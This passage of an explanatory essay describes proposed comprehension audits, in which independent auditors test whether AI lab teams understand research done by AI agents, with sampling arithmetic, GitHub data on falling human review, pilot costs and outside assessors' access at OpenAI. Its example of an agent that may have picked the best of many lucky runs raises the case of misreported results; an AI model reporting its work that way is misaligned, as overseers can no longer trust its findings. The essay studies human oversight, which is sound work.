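The auditors, who have the technical skills of experts in the field, start by learning how the laboratory works, as new researchers would. They then follow its projects and choose contributions to audit, some at random and others because of warning signs such as very little human review. They study the plans, code and results without telling the team. Once they are ready, they give the team too little notice to learn what it should already have known.

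The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. Each important aspect needs at least one team member who can explain it, but nobody has to know everything. The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole industry has trouble doing so.

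Suppose agents used 40 runs for the arithmetic experiment from the first section, and a researcher now wants to put the worked examples late in a large model's training. An auditor might ask how many runs gave no improvement and why the agent stopped when it did. If nobody on the team knows, they can't say whether the agent found a real effect or chose the best of many lucky results. A team that understands its experiment can still pass with a wrong conclusion, because the rubric has auditors advise on errors of scientific judgement rather than fail the team for them.

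The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for closing the gap. After a failure, the laboratory must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release systems and force it to withdraw affected ones. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals face no penalty in their performance reviews, because fear of one would give people a reason to hide what they don't know. This differs from OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases, which make senior leaders personally answerable, though a laboratory could do both.

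The number of audits is calculated the same way as the number of runs to sample. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits for a 90% chance. The audits are therefore meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding, and auditors have to rely on warning signs to find isolated cases.

### Evidence and costs

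Bodkin and colleagues support their claim of declining attention with data from public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with later quarters up to mid-2026. By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their earlier level for changes with visible signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes.

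The other results are less clear. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter with automated tools, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

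Fewer comments per line suggest that reviewers pay less attention to each line, but a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. The decline for changes without visible AI use is also ambiguous, since programmers may have used AI without leaving a trace. Public projects also differ from private laboratories. The data make the worry plausible, but nobody has measured how well laboratory staff understand their agents' work.

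No one has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier laboratory either. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot with 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. Two auditors would work full-time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours combined. Laboratory staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting onboarding and providing access. The auditors would grade separately at first, and the pilot would aim for at least 90% agreement between them.

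That works out at about 45 auditor-hours and seven staff-hours per audit, which is too much time to audit individual runs in a class that admits 24 or more a day. A laboratory could instead audit the class itself once per renewal, along with a few of the results that people have adopted. To test the approvers, an auditor could show them ten new proposals and ask which ones the class would admit and why. Approvers who can't predict that the ten-hour fine-tune wouldn't be admitted don't understand the class they approved.

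A pilot that found no gaps would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that staff understand their work or that the audits are too easy. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their grading rules are immature. The strongest reason to try audits anyway may be their effect on people who expect to be audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

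Some researchers who hope to automate AI research without human inspection might object that AI reviewers will eventually understand the work better than people do. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown review by AI alone to be adequate. They would accept less human oversight if somebody produced a strong safety case for it, but Westover doubts that anyone can do so for a dangerous model.

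The auditors also need access and independence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. The assessors can talk to researchers and see some internal resources, including checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. Their first assessments are supposed to complement the company's safety cases. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

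One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This restriction may be tolerable for a study of code and training data, but it would limit a comprehension audit much more, because the main evidence in such an audit is what employees say in conversation.
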